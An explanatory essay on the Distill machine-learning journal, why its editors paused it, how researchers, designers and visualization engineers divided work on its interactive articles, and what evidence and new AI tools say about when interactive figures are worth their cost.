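# Pairing researchers with designers and visualization engineers: lessons from Distill

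## What did Distill try to do, and why did its editors stop?

Distill was an online scientific journal about machine learning, the field in which computer programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both of Google's research group Google Brain, formally launched it on March 20, 2017, after several months of informal operation. Their announcement that day, *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research (the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator) as collaborators. The editors put the journal on hiatus on July 2, 2021, at first for one year, and now describe the hiatus as indefinite on the journal's home page.

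The journal was best known for interactive articles, which are web articles that let readers manipulate some of the figures, for example by changing a parameter. One early article lets readers experiment with t-SNE, a method that flattens data with many dimensions into a map, to get a feel for where it works well. Another lets readers feed examples to a network that models handwriting and watch its inner activity. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, described a more ambitious ideal in the launch post *Distill*, in which explanation, code, data and graphics share one environment and readers change the models themselves to test hypotheses. Distill never required interactivity. Its editors asked for outstanding communication on the submission page, and said this often, but not always, meant interactive media.

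By the time they stopped, the editors believed that such articles are rare because they take great effort and an unusual mix of scientific and design skill. This suggests that researchers should work with a designer and a visualization engineer. Here, a designer decides what a figure includes, how it looks and how a reader moves through it, while a visualization engineer programs interactive figures and the software that feeds them data or model outputs. The editors never tested this arrangement as a policy. Their experience is evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on what they set out to do and what went wrong.

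### The argument of "Research Debt"

Before Distill, Olah explained machine learning on a personal blog. People had read its articles more than two million times, and most of them took 50 to 200 hours to write. Olah (2017) described a growing worry that explaining other people's discoveries mattered less than research, and offered the idea of research debt in response.

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) set out the idea in full two days after the launch. Programmers speak of technical debt when they write software in a way that saves time now but causes trouble later. Researchers build up a similar debt when they publish ideas without properly digesting and explaining them. *Distillation and Pedagogy*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces the essay's list of the forms this debt takes: poor explanations, ideas left unpolished since their first rough version, bad notation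 that a field is stuck with, and the noise of too many papers. Olah and Carter thought experts mostly feel the debt as noise.

Their argument starts from interpretive labor, the effort needed to get an idea across, which either the explainer or each reader must supply. Suppose N researchers want to understand one another's work. Each writes one explanation, which takes an amount of effort a however large the group is, and reads the other N − 1, which take effort b apiece. Each researcher's total effort therefore grows roughly as a + bN. More effort from the writer can reduce b for every reader, and because N multiplies only b, the case for that extra effort gets stronger as the audience grows. The same formula applies to a single author with N readers, where a is the author's effort and bN is the readers' combined effort. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so a change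 that saves each of them one second saves about 28 hours in all, which the essay rounds to 30.

The expression also explains how fields break up. Past a certain size, the bN term represents more effort than anyone can manage, so researchers protect themselves by specializing, and it gets harder for them to build on each other's work. Olah and Carter did not try to measure a or b for any real field, so the expression is best read as describing which kind of effort grows and which does not.

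Olah and Carter argued that a field could not reduce its debt by hiring good writers to tidy up finished research, because a good explanation often transforms the idea. The explainer may have to find a new notation, a better abstraction or a different picture, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. The editors later gave an example in Distill (2018), an update on the journal's progress. Gabriel Goh had written an article on momentum, a technique in which each step of a training procedure carries over some of the motion of the previous step. Its behavior depends on eigenvalues, which in this case describe how sharply the problem curves in different directions. While turning a mental picture of this behavior into a working interactive diagram, Goh found places where the picture was incomplete. Adding momentum flattens the spread of eigenvalues in ways Goh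 had not expected.

If explaining is that close to research, one person cannot write an adequate textbook for a whole field, because no one has the energy to rework every idea from scratch. Researchers also cannot pass the work to less skilled non-experts, who lack the understanding it requires. Olah and Carter called this work research distillation, which is unrelated to the distillation technique of training one AI model on another's outputs. They wanted the "research distiller" to become a recognized role beside the theoretician and the experimentalist.

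The ban on non-experts only rules out leaving the refinement of an idea to people who do not understand it. An expert can still have someone else draw the figures or write the code. *Research Debt* itself was mainly Olah's writing with Carter's illustrations.

### A journal as the remedy

Olah and Carter then asked why so few researchers distill. They thought plenty of people wanted to do this work but had no career path, no place to learn it and few examples to follow. The underlying problem, in their view, was that colleagues did not regard it as a real research contribution. They thought researchers' liking for work that looks difficult was a minor factor, and they doubted that researchers dislike explaining.

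Carter and Olah observed that no machine learning venue was dedicated to such work and that traditional venues, which publish static documents, could not carry interactive figures. Without a venue, authors got no academic credit and so could not draw on the support that academia gives to ordinary research. Some got around this by wrapping their work in a conventional "proxy paper", but Distill's editors thought this multiplied the effort and divided readers' attention. The theory was that publishing explanations in a proper journal would earn credit for the people who made them, and that more people would then produce them. Distill therefore adopted peer review, obtained a serial number, registered with the CrossRef index and was listed in Google Scholar. The founders also added a prize, toward which Olah gave $25,000, and free software for building articles.

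Olah also wanted a neutral site where authors from several institutions could publish together on equal terms, because a personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner and a company blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere.

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers, which its editors said had drawn over a million unique readers and 2.9 million page views. The papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put Distill in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes so little can more easily publish only what will have an impact. One or two heavily cited papers can also raise an average of 12 substantially.

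Those papers took both authors and editors a lot of work. The editors told prospective authors that an article often took more than 100 hours. They also knew from the start that most researchers lacked some of the skills, especially design, so they mentored them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were unpaid volunteers who did this on top of their research jobs. Reviews became slow and indecisive. The prize had attracted 59 entries, including lecture series many hours long, and the editors had not managed to award it.

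The editors responded by making Distill more like other journals. According to the journal's submission page, they dropped their mentoring role, considered only complete manuscripts and judged them as submitted. The new policy also said that when an editor had a conflict of interest, an outside researcher would act as editor for that article.

### The 2021 diagnosis

Three years later the team abandoned its founding theory. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, Distill (2021). The team no longer thought that publication in a journal like theirs did much to change how institutions treat unusual work. In their view, more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and journal publication didn't sway conservative ones. They now thought authors were held back mainly by the effort an article takes and "the unusual combination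 of scientific and design expertise required," rather than by the lack of a venue.

Distill's editors still believed that the journal had done a lot of good. They credited their mentoring, the article template that many outside authors had adopted, excellent articles by people involved in the journal, and the encouragement and community that authors found there. None of these requires a journal, and the editors had come to think that being a journal hindered some of them.

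Mentoring was the clearest case, because an editor who had spent weeks championing an author's article had to accept or reject it at the end, which the editors found hard for both parties. The help also came too late, since advice on how to present an idea is most useful near the beginning of a project and editors first saw the work after its foundations were set. Deep editing could also amount to a co-author's share of the work. Authors sometimes offered co-authorship, which would have been fair for tens of hours of work, but an editor who accepted it could no longer judge the article independently.

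Another difficulty was that editors wrote articles themselves. Few people cared enough about interactive explanation to put in the hours, so many of those who did both edited and wrote for the journal. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, attacked Distill on this point in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Anderson counted 26 authors across ten articles, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors of Distill. Those 12 were bylines shared by three people. Olah had six, Carter had five, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after publishing there, had one. Together they held nearly half of the bylines. Google owned the journal's web domain, and Anderson could find no record of Distill as a separate organization, although its founders had called it independent. Anderson also noted that output was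 not growing, with one paper so far that year, and that the editors had not answered emailed questions.

Anderson proposed separating Distill from Google and giving it an editorial board and a layer of management, as publishers usually have. In the hiatus post, Distill's editors defended their own articles as a public good and concluded that a structure that made a public good look corrupt was probably a poor one. Because of the suspicion, they had already held back several editors' articles that they thought readers would value. They ended up closer to the opposite view from Anderson's, recommending self-publication for most work on one-off websites, which can be as neutral as a journal and need no gatekeeper.

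The editors linked these conflicts directly to burnout, which several volunteers had suffered. They argued that people burn out when their goals conflict or when they cannot reach the goals they set. The editors' own wishes to mentor authors and to write conflicted with their duties to reject papers and appear independent. They had also put more than 50 hours of help into some early articles, an invisible effort comparable to writing a short article, and still felt that they were falling short. By 2021 the tired editors were running a much slower review process than they had promised. They feared that a half-hearted Distill would harm authors and might discourage others from starting something better.

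### Rival explanations

This account comes from the editors of a small journal, who state its central claims as beliefs. They cited no survey of hiring or promotion committees to show that institutions were not persuaded, and no comparison with a similar journal that paid its staff or worked under different rules. Distill may instead have failed because nobody was paid, or because a journal was the wrong way to teach people to explain. Both explanations fit many of the same facts.

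Burnout, unpaid work and conflicting roles largely explain why Distill closed, but they explain less about why interactive articles are rare. Such articles took a lot of work even before the journal existed. Olah's blog articles took 50 to 200 hours each, with no editor, review or conflict of interest. An author who self-publishes today avoids the journal's delays but still needs the time and the design skill.

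One author's account also fits the diagnosis well. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) estimated that a Distill article took about twice as long as a conference paper to write, and about twice as long to review. The draft was restarted from scratch a couple of times, and the editors spent a lot of time teaching the skills that the article needed. However, Greydanus later helped draft the hiatus post, so the account is hardly independent.

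The low number of papers, 12, could reflect a shortage of editors rather than a shortage of able authors. If lack of a venue had been the main obstacle, one would expect a prestigious new venue with a million readers to attract many more articles. But a journal's output also depends on how many manuscripts its editors can handle and how many they reject, and Distill's editors were over capacity and had very high standards. The number of submissions and rejections would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but it appears in neither the 2018 update nor the hiatus post.

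The 2018 policy change was a rough test of the journal-structure explanation. The editors formally gave up mentoring and brought in outsiders to handle conflicts of interest, which should have eased the strain if their double role was the main cause. Three years later they were burnt out anyway. But the test was flawed, because the mentoring does not seem to have stopped. In January 2020, Greydanus described hands-on teaching by the editors, and in the hiatus post the team still called feedback and mentoring Distill's largest function. Perhaps the editors could not keep to their own rule because most submissions were not good enough without their help, which would support the skills explanation.

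Unpaid labor is harder to dismiss as a reason the editors stopped. Mentoring twelve papers at 20 to 80 hours each comes to 240 to 960 hours over nearly two years. Even the upper figure is less than a third of one full-time job. The estimate leaves out rejected manuscripts, reviewing, the prize and the software, but it includes the editors' own papers, which presumably needed less teaching. This much work can exhaust a few volunteers with demanding jobs but be ordinary for a small paid staff.

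A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* made much the same case, arguing that Distill's troubles were operational and "entirely fixable by money". The commenter suggested that a funder could hire junior or mid-level machine learning practitioners, along with visualization designers and front-end engineers, for whom there is a large job market. Another participant replied that a successor would need at least two full-time editors committed to its mission. This participant said that what was scarce was highly skilled work that depends on a particular aesthetic sense, and that a part-time editor who delegated it to juniors would have more to do for the first six months or so than one who worked alone. The same participant later said this reply had been too negative and that a new attempt with proper funding would be exciting.

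Both commenters would pay people and accept that the founders' vision is hard to replace. They disagree about whether a funder can hire people who already have design skills or must have editors train them. Distill's record can't settle this because the journal had no paid designers or editors. *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), a post for which the managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel take responsibility, describes plans for a philanthropically funded journal of AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The journal will pay its reviewers and credit them by name, and its founders hope to publish papers about a month after submission. Success would suggest that money can speed up reviewing, but it would not show how to fund design work, because the plan doesn't include helping authors design figures, which took up much of the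 Distill editors' time.

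## Who does what on an interactive research article?

An interactive article takes at least six kinds of work: finding a result and checking that it holds, choosing the idea readers should take away, designing a figure that conveys it, programming the figure, writing the text, and fixing errors and keeping the page running after publication. Distill's editors never set out such a list, but it is useful for sorting the credits on their articles. One person can do most of these jobs, as several of Distill's authors did, but checking is better left to someone else because people tend to miss mistakes in their own work.

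### Two articles by teams

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson and colleagues, combines two existing methods from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how that produces its behavior. Feature visualization generates an image showing what makes a chosen part of a vision model respond strongly. Attribution estimates how much each part of a model contributed to its answer. The paper's interactive figures use both, so a reader looking at a photograph of a Labrador retriever can see that the model has detected floppy ears and how much this contributed to the right answer.

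The paper ends by listing what each of its seven authors did. Alexander Mordvintsev made the early demonstrations in 2015, and Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution. Katherine Ye prototyped interfaces that trace the model's answer to positions in the image. Johnson built a flow diagram of groups of neurons, the model's basic computing units. Satyanarayan then created most of the final interfaces, with "extensive design input and polish" from Carter. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of Lucid, the software library behind the visualizations. Olah also wrote most of the attribution code, and Schubert set up the workflows that generated the diagrams.

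Several of these people crossed roles. Satyanarayan built the figures but also wrote the text with Olah, and the two worked out a "grammar" of the interfaces one could build from the available techniques. Johnson helped frame the argument and coined one of its main terms with Olah. Olah worked on the concepts, the text, the code and the early interface ideas.

The subject made it hard to separate design from research. A single layer of the model contains tens of thousands of neurons, far more than a reader can take in, so the team used a mathematical technique to combine them into a small number of groups. Any such grouping loses information, and someone must choose what to preserve. Different groupings are best for describing what the model detected, what would change its behavior, and what caused its present answer, so the right choice depends on what the figure is for. When a designer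 asks for fewer groups, the approximation therefore gets rougher, and the researcher's choice of approximation determines what readers will see.

Design also influenced the research. Attribution usually connected a model's input to its output. While deciding what readers should be able to explore, the team extended it to connections between the model's middle layers, and credited careful interface design for this step.

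Carter had a different role a year later in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Carter, Zan Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues. Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments. Armstrong helped with the interactive diagrams and the writing, Johnson inspired the original idea, and Olah contributed to the technical work and the text.

An activation atlas is a map of what a vision model can recognize. The team fed a million images through the model and recorded its internal activity at one random position in each. They arranged these records on a flat map with similar ones close together and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the records and generated an image of what the average represents. Readers can zoom in and find regions of fur, water, text or fruit.

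While comparing the regions for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the team noticed that one pattern seemed to represent both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the model changed its answer to great white shark. A single example could be luck, but Schubert analyzed ten such patches, each on 1,000 images. They changed the model's answer to the intended one about two times in five, or about half the time when the team chose the best corner and size for the patch. The team tested only one model, but they divided the work sensibly. The idea came from the first author's map, and Schubert measured how often it worked.

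The people who did the design work on these two articles had unusually technical backgrounds. Satyanarayan came from data visualization and human-computer interaction, according to the editors in Distill's 2018 update. Johnson's online résumé, *Ian Johnson*, lists degrees in applied mathematics and computational science, followed by several jobs in data visualization and four years at Google as a senior user-experience engineer. Armstrong told Rodenbeck, of the design studio Stamen, about teaching high school mathematics, studying bioinformatics and then spending six years at Google, mostly on revenue forecasting. By 2018 Armstrong was a "data visualization engineer and designer" on a Google science team, according to the SciPy conference profile *Zan Armstrong*.

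Carter and Olah signed Distill's launch announcement, Carter as a software engineer and Olah as a research scientist. Carter had also written a popular tool, available on GitHub, that converts spreadsheet data into formats for the web, and had co-written a paper on visualizing neural networks, listed among the publications of Google Research's *Big Picture Group*.

A lab that hires a graphic designer with no quantitative training would therefore be trying something neither article tested. Carter, Johnson and Armstrong also all worked at Google in this period, so the researchers had such people close at hand. A university group might have to find and pay them.

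### An article with one name on it

*Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) has one author, the optimization researcher Gabriel Goh, but its acknowledgments show that several colleagues helped him. Goh thanked Carter for "complete redesigns of many of my original interactive widgets," giving all the figures a consistent look and making the page run faster. Olah gave feedback on everything from the structure of the content to the alignment of the equations. Nielsen suggested the title, and another colleague helped edit the earliest drafts.

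Goh still did the work that exposed the gap in his own mental picture of momentum, and the article's mathematics suggests what that gap was.

Goh analyzed a simple problem shaped like a bowl that curves sharply in some directions and gently in others. Each direction has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures its curvature. Plain gradient descent, the method that momentum adds to, repeatedly steps downhill. With a step size of α, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − αλ. The same α applies to every direction, and one large enough for the gentle directions can overshoot in the sharp ones. Goh's example has three directions, with eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With the best step size, the error shrinks by about 20 percent per step in the middle direction but by only about 2 percent in the other two.

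Momentum adds a second setting, β, which controls how much of the previous step carries over. If β is large enough, the error in the long run is multiplied by √β at each step, whatever the curvature. Under the best α and β for the same example, the errors in all three directions shrink by about 18 percent per step, even though the curvatures differ a hundredfold. This is probably the flattening of eigenvalues that Goh had not expected.

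The editors did not describe the moment of discovery, but an interactive figure could have led to it. In a static chart, an author can choose a few familiar settings and draw roughly what they expect. A figure with sliders for α and β has to compute the right result for every combination, including ones the author has never considered.

Some mistakes remained despite the figures and the editors' help. An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial mistakes in the manuscript, and after publication a reader found another in one of the equations. At least one is still there, in a footnote that gives the factor √β as 2√β. At a typical β of 0.99, this would mean that the error almost doubles at every step instead of shrinking.

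### Timing, decisions and credit

These cases suggest some practical choices for a team. Distill's editors stated some of them outright, and others are inferences from what happened.

The editors said that design advice should come early, and the momentum article shows why. Carter had to redesign widgets that Goh had already built. By contrast, Satyanarayan and Johnson helped develop the framing of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as well as its figures, so they must have joined before its structure was final.

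However, Goh might never have found the gap if a designer had taken over the figures at the start. This suggests that the researcher should build a rough version, or at least work closely with whoever builds it, and that the designer should see it before anyone polishes it. Ye's prototypes and Satyanarayan's final interfaces followed roughly this order.

A team should also agree on who decides whether a figure is accurate. This is also an inference, since neither team's contributions statement assigns anyone the final decision. The atlas team faced such a choice when they decided how to group the model's activity. They tried standard clustering methods, which are designed to find groups that exist in the data, but chose a grid, partly because the images from clustering looked worse to them and partly because a grid lets readers zoom in and out smoothly. They chose it even though a grid can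 average together things that don't belong together, and a poor choice of cell size can hide important features. They explained the choice and its risks in a section on limitations.

Both reasons for the grid concerned the reader's experience, but using it also affected what the map shows. It would be sensible to let a researcher who understands the method veto a misleading figure, and to let the designer choose its form within that limit. The researcher should try the figure as a reader would, because a figure can give a false impression even when all its numbers are correct. Olah and colleagues made avoiding such impressions a key test of whether an interface deserves trust.

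Credit for design varied between the articles. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists Satyanarayan as second author and Carter as fourth, but Carter received only thanks for redesigning Goh's figures. Co-authorship created a conflict for Distill's editors. A team outside a journal doesn't have that conflict, so it has little reason not to list a designer who did substantial work as an author. A contributions statement is also useful, because readers can learn little about who did what from the order of names. For example, Mordvintsev made the earliest demonstrations for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* but is listed last.

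The editors also said that mentoring an author conflicts with judging the article. Olah and Carter co-wrote both team articles, so Justin Gilmer was acting editor for the first and Phillip Isola for the second. Authors who publish on their own website don't need an editor's approval, but the errors in Goh's manuscript are a good reason to ask someone outside the team to check the work.

Teams most easily forget maintenance, and neither contributions statement mentions it. Distill kept each article in a public code repository where readers could suggest corrections, and one reader fixed typographical and grammatical errors throughout Goh's article. Many figures also came with notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and change the code. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3 percent of the readers of the articles that included them. Someone has to respond to corrections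 and keep the notebooks working as the software around them changes, and it seems wise to decide who will do this before publication.

### Learning the missing skills

A researcher can also learn to do the design and programming. The best evidence comes from the Parametric Press, a digital magazine of interactive articles. Fred Hohman launched it in 2018 while a doctoral student in computing at Georgia Tech, according to Storybench's *Behind the Scenes Interviews*. Some of its authors cared about a particular issue or dataset, while others wanted to use the medium but lacked the expertise. The editors saw them improve at interactive communication as they would at any other skill, through practice, feedback and repeated revision.

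One author, Omar Shehata, had wanted for years to write an interactive explanation of how JPEG images work, but told the editors that there had never been the opportunity, support or incentive to do it. The finished article drew wide interest. This case fits Distill's original theory better than the editors' later view that a venue was not the main obstacle.

The Parametric Press authors learned with help from their editors, who advised them on graphics and page layout, drawing on research into visualization and learning. The editors also supplied the publishing software, patched it when it fell short, and archived a copy of every article so that it would still work if web technology changed. Distill's editors gave much the same kind of help. The Parametric Press editors did not report how many hours their authors needed or how many gave up, and they did not compare their authors with teams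 that included a designer.

Learning is also harder than in a better-established craft. Matthew Conlen's thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, notes that authors use complex, general-purpose programming tools and get little guidance on effective design. Conlen attributed this partly to a lack of evidence about how people use such articles. Beginners therefore have few tested rules to study and depend heavily on feedback from someone more experienced.

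Learning to build interactive figures makes the most sense for a researcher who expects to write several of these articles, since the skill carries over. Someone who wants to explain a single result would probably do better to learn just enough to build a rough figure, then find a collaborator to design the final one. AI tools that write code make the rough figure easier to produce, but a beginner still has to judge whether it is clear and correct.

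## When is an interactive article worth its cost, now that AI can write the code?

Fifty hours of extra work on an article is 180,000 seconds. To make up for that time, each reader has to save 1.8 seconds if 100,000 people read the article, or six minutes if only 500 do. These figures apply the a + bN expression from *Research Debt*, and they suggest that the extra work is well worth it for a popular article. Distill's first 12 papers averaged about 80,000 readers each, so a typical one needed to save each reader a little over two seconds to make up for fifty extra hours.

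The calculation assumes that readers save time, but a good figure may slow them down by giving them something to try. *Crossing the Chasm* (Snyder, Stone and Heer, 2026) argues that when a graphic is meant to communicate, speed matters less than whether readers learned what the author intended. The calculation also treats everyone's time alike, although six minutes of a specialist's working day may be worth more than 1.8 seconds from each of 200 passers-by. An article's authors could also have spent the 50 hours on clearer text, a better static figure or another experiment, so interactivity is worth the time only if it is more useful than the best of those alternatives.

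Readers who never use an interactive figure also gain nothing from its interactivity. If only 3 percent used it, the same share that opened Distill's notebooks, the figure would have to save each user one minute to be worth making in an article with 100,000 readers, and three hours and 20 minutes in an article with 500.

### How readers use interactive figures

Running a notebook takes more effort than moving a slider, so 3 percent is probably too low for figures. The New York Times has said that only a fraction of its readers interact with anything beyond static content, and suggested that designers move away from interactivity. Conlen noted that this remark has become a rule of thumb, partly because large publishers release so little other data. He worried that it leads designers to choose worse presentations.

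Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) collected better data for *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web* by recording what readers did on three public articles. The articles covered musical rhythm, tuning a guitar, and dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes t-SNE. Conlen's thesis gives the results in detail, mostly for people reading on a computer.

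About 85 percent of the rhythm article's readers played the beats in its figures. In the guitar article, the median reader plucked the strings of an on-screen guitar 22 times, but only 14 percent of readers played an example of a more advanced tuning method, and 2 percent changed its settings. The third article hid descriptions of some algorithms behind buttons, and 41 percent of the readers who reached the end never clicked any of them. The median reader never touched the article's slider.

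Readers seem willing to use an interactive figure when it makes the article's main point, but they tend to ignore extras. The Times's remark is therefore a better argument against optional controls than against interactivity in general. Anything readers need to know should be visible without a click.

The visits were short, however, with median times of 78 to 116 seconds on computers and 20 to 41 seconds on phones. Someone who stays for two minutes can't save six minutes of reading on that page. For an article with 500 readers, the savings would have to come from a few people who would otherwise have spent hours on the original paper.

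### Do readers learn more?

In a 2020 review covered by Storybench, Fred Hohman, Conlen and colleagues linked the techniques used in interactive articles to research on learning. One technique asks readers to draw their guess at a trend before they see the data, which makes them notice what they had assumed. Hohman told Storybench that such techniques moderately improve how much people remember. But he and his colleagues conceded in the review that few people had tested interactive articles directly, and Conlen's thesis describes their usefulness as resting on an assumption.

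Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Thinking Like a Scientist*. They randomly assigned 605 US adults, about 200 per group, to an interactive tutorial, a static PDF of the same material, or no tutorial. A team at Google had made the tutorials, which covered fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, and language models. Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as a hiring system trained on ten years of résumés.

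After adjustment for starting scores, the PDF readers finished about one percentage point behind the people who used the interactive version, a difference well within chance. The margin of error runs from about five points in favor of the PDF to seven points against it, so a large advantage for interactivity looks unlikely on this test. However, the people who had read nothing finished only four points behind, which was also within chance, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest difference between the two versions.

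Zhao and colleagues still called the interactive tutorials effective, because their readers' scores rose on three of the four topics. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, since people who received no tutorial also improved on the datasets topic, from 46 to 58 percent. The results also varied by topic. Readers of the interactive tutorials improved more at proposing solutions to fairness problems, while PDF readers improved more at identifying problems with datasets. On language models, all three groups did worse on some measures.

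The most encouraging result was that readers of the interactive version did better than people with no tutorial on questions about topics their tutorial hadn't covered, though not measurably better than PDF readers. How often people interacted mostly didn't predict how much they learned. The study measured only short-term learning, and participants had to spend at least five minutes with the interactive version, longer than most of Conlen's readers stayed.

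Other comparisons favor interactivity more clearly. Transformer Explainer is a web page that runs a small language model and shows how text passes through it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of such tools, that Transformer Explainer's users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read blog posts or watched videos. But this compares whole explanations, so the tool may have done better because it was better designed or explained more. Zhao and colleagues kept the content the same, so their result is a better guide to what interactivity adds.

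Lincroft and colleagues also ran their own study with 61 non-experts. Of these, 29 used Transformer Explainer and 32 used PatchLens, a new tool that lets people move a piece of a model's internal state from one prompt to another and see how the output changes. Twenty-one of the PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the Transformer Explainer users. Yet the researchers did not detect a difference in what the two groups knew afterwards. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is another reason not to treat activity as proof of learning.

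An author therefore has to achieve the 1.8 seconds in the break-even calculation with the particular figure. Present evidence doesn't justify assuming that adding a slider is enough.

### What AI has made cheap

The change in cost is much clearer. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) wrote that building an interpretability tool is now often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt." Their post, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, appeared on the blog of Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. They added that the results are hard to find and unorganized, so they launched a public map of tools, papers and replications. They were describing their experience of research tools and did not measure the cost of articles, but an interactive figure is similar software.

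AI can reduce programming time, but the other work on an interactive article remains. Distill's editors gave total hours without dividing them by task, so the split here is invented for illustration. If programming took 30 of the 50 extra hours and AI cut that to three, 23 extra hours would remain. Saving each of 500 readers about two minutes and 45 seconds would make up for that time. Even if AI eliminated the programming time entirely, 20 hours would remain, and each reader would still need to save two minutes and 24 seconds.

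*Demonstrating ViviDoc* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to automate more of the work while leaving a person in charge. The user enters a topic, such as the rank of a matrix. An AI agent called the Planner divides it into short units and writes a plan for each one. The user can edit the plan directly or ask a chatbot to change it. A second agent, the Executor, then writes the text and code, and a third, the Evaluator, checks the result and can send parts back.

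The plan for each figure has four parts. In an example about π, the *state* contains a circle's radius, which readers can set between 0.5 and 5, and the circumference, diameter and ratio calculated from it. The *render* describes what appears on screen, and the *transition* describes what happens when a reader drags the slider. The *constraint* is what the reader should notice, here that the ratio stays at about 3.14 whatever the radius. A person can correct any part of the plan before the Executor writes any code, much as a designer and researcher might agree on a sketch before handing it to a visualization engineer.

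Tang and colleagues compared ViviDoc with a single request to the same AI model on ten topics. Three experts rated each document from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it. ViviDoc's documents averaged 4.17 for content richness, 4.00 for interaction and 3.73 for visual quality, compared with 2.07, 2.40 and 2.37 for the documents produced by a single request.

These are large gaps, but the researchers switched off human review for the comparison. The ratings therefore support having an AI system plan before it writes code, but they don't show how much a person's edits improve the result. Three other people tried the editing interface and found it easy to use. No readers took a test, and the comparison didn't include an article by a skilled human team.

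### The work that still needs evidence

With ViviDoc's Planner, AI has also begun to choose what readers should take away. The experts' ratings suggest that the Planner does this reasonably well for established topics. But Tang and colleagues drew their ten topics from a collection of published interactive documents, so someone had already found an idea worth showing for each one. An author explaining a new result often has to find that idea for the first time, and the study did not test whether the Planner can do this.

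ViviDoc's Evaluator checks whether the text is coherent and whether every part exists and is valid web code, but a figure can pass those checks and still be wrong. If an author gave the Executor the mistaken factor 2√β from Gabriel Goh's footnote on momentum, it could build a smooth, attractive slider for the wrong formula.

Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) tried to automate more of this judgment in *Evaluating Interactivity*. Their system maps everything a reader can do in an interactive explanation and compares that map with an ideal one for the topic. They ran it on 2,497 AI-generated explanations of computer science concepts, and people rated a sample of 166. On a typical mix of explanations, the system's scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings of interactivity (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

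Wang and colleagues then tried a set chosen to be misleading, including explanations that looked good but had weak interactions. The correlation fell to 0.21, low enough that it could be due to chance. Authors need the most help with these cases, because a page that looks broken is easy to reject. A more conventional method, in which AI-written tests clicked through each page, did even worse. On the typical mix, pages that scored higher on those tests tended to get lower ratings from people, apparently because the tests often failed on complex but good designs. Wang and colleagues also state that their system doesn't assess whether the content is correct or whether anyone learns from it. Most of the models they tested are now old, so today's models may produce better pages, but that doesn't make the method of checking them more reliable.

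Mathematics allows a stronger check. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to translate written proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Readers then choose a number and see whether the proof works for it. One theorem states that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. Setting x to 2 gives 3, which is prime, and the page marks the step that fails. The numbers come from running the verified proof, so the AI model can't simply make them up.

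In a study with 16 people, those who used these proofs gave more correct and more detailed answers than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. This is promising, but the study was small and covered only fairly simple algebra. An AI model also matches Lean steps to written sentences, and Lean can't verify those matches. Authors in other fields can borrow part of the idea by having figures compute their values from the real model or data, though they would still have to check that the caption describes those values correctly.

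A figure has to be tested on readers, and asking them comprehension questions is a better test than asking whether they like it. Kambhamettu and colleagues cite e-Proofs, an earlier project whose annotated videos students liked but which did not measurably improve their comprehension. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) tested people with the same comprehension questions before and after they read a news article, a paper's abstract or a social media thread, and found that the thread taught them least. Such a test also needs a comparison group, since participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues improved even without a tutorial.

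Writing good quiz questions takes work. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a study of AI-generated links within a research paper, recruited 56 students and used 38 of them in pilots, partly to try out several versions of the quiz. Reading order also matters. In *ReLay* (2026), all 50 participants read static summaries before interactive ones written by AI. The interactive summaries were also shorter, so practice or length could explain a difference in scores.

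AI-written code makes it easier to compare static and interactive figures fairly. An author can now ask an AI agent for both versions of a figure, randomly assign each reader in a small group to one version, and ask them all to predict a case they haven't seen. A dozen readers are too few to show whether the interactive version is better on average, but their answers can reveal a serious misunderstanding before publication.

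### Choosing a format

A static figure should be the default. It suits a point that readers can grasp from one view or a few panels side by side, and it is usually enough when the audience is small. Authors can improve one in little time by coloring a word in the text to match a line in a chart, or by putting a small icon next to a term. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments*, found such devices in 374 of 1,470 recent papers on visualization. In most of those papers, authors used them to point readers to a figure or another part of the paper. The effect of these devices on readers is not yet well understood.

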